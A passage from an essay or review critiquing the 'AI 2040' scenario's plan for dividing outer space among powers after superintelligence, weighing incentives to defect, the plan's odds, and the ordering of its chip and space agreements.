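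Winners might also have motives to defect. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum fears that the plan would give a dictator permanent power over as many as 10⁵² future people in China's share of space. Others object to giving large regions to religious fundamentalists or other fanatics, who could ask their AIs to keep them faithful for ever. Defenders of the epilogue answer that "live and let live" has worked better than wars of religion. But someone who believed the neighbours were about to ruin half the universe might still feel obliged to seize that half first.

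### A plan is not a forecast

Bayesian Investor's review *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026) describes *AI 2040* as "halfway between a science fiction story and a proposed treaty". The two halves need different tests. A forecast should give a realistic chance to what actually happens, and by that standard nobody should rely on *AI 2040* for peace in space. Its creators put the chance of the plan, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo gives it about a 15 per cent chance of ending in total catastrophe even if governments adopt it. Together, these estimates imply a 4 to 17 per cent chance that governments follow the plan and avoid catastrophe.

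A treaty should be judged by whether its members would keep to it once it was in force, however unlikely they were to sign. *AI 2040* tests its chip deal against a hostile China, but it never tests its division of space against a hostile America. The team wrote America to make only good choices, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when it benefits from cheating. That is a reasonable way to show what a wise American government could achieve. But if SpaceX gives the United States nearly all of the world's launch capacity, the country with the best chance of expanding early will be the one written never to cheat.

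The order of events is another weakness, but it is easier to fix. The powers agree on chips around 2030 but divide space only after 2040, when superintelligence could quickly change their relative strength. Forethought advises making a deal before anyone knows who will lead. The chip deal could therefore include a promise that nobody will build self-copying factories in space, or send probes to other stars, until everyone has agreed on shares. Both sides would give up almost nothing by promising this in 2030, because neither could do those things yet.
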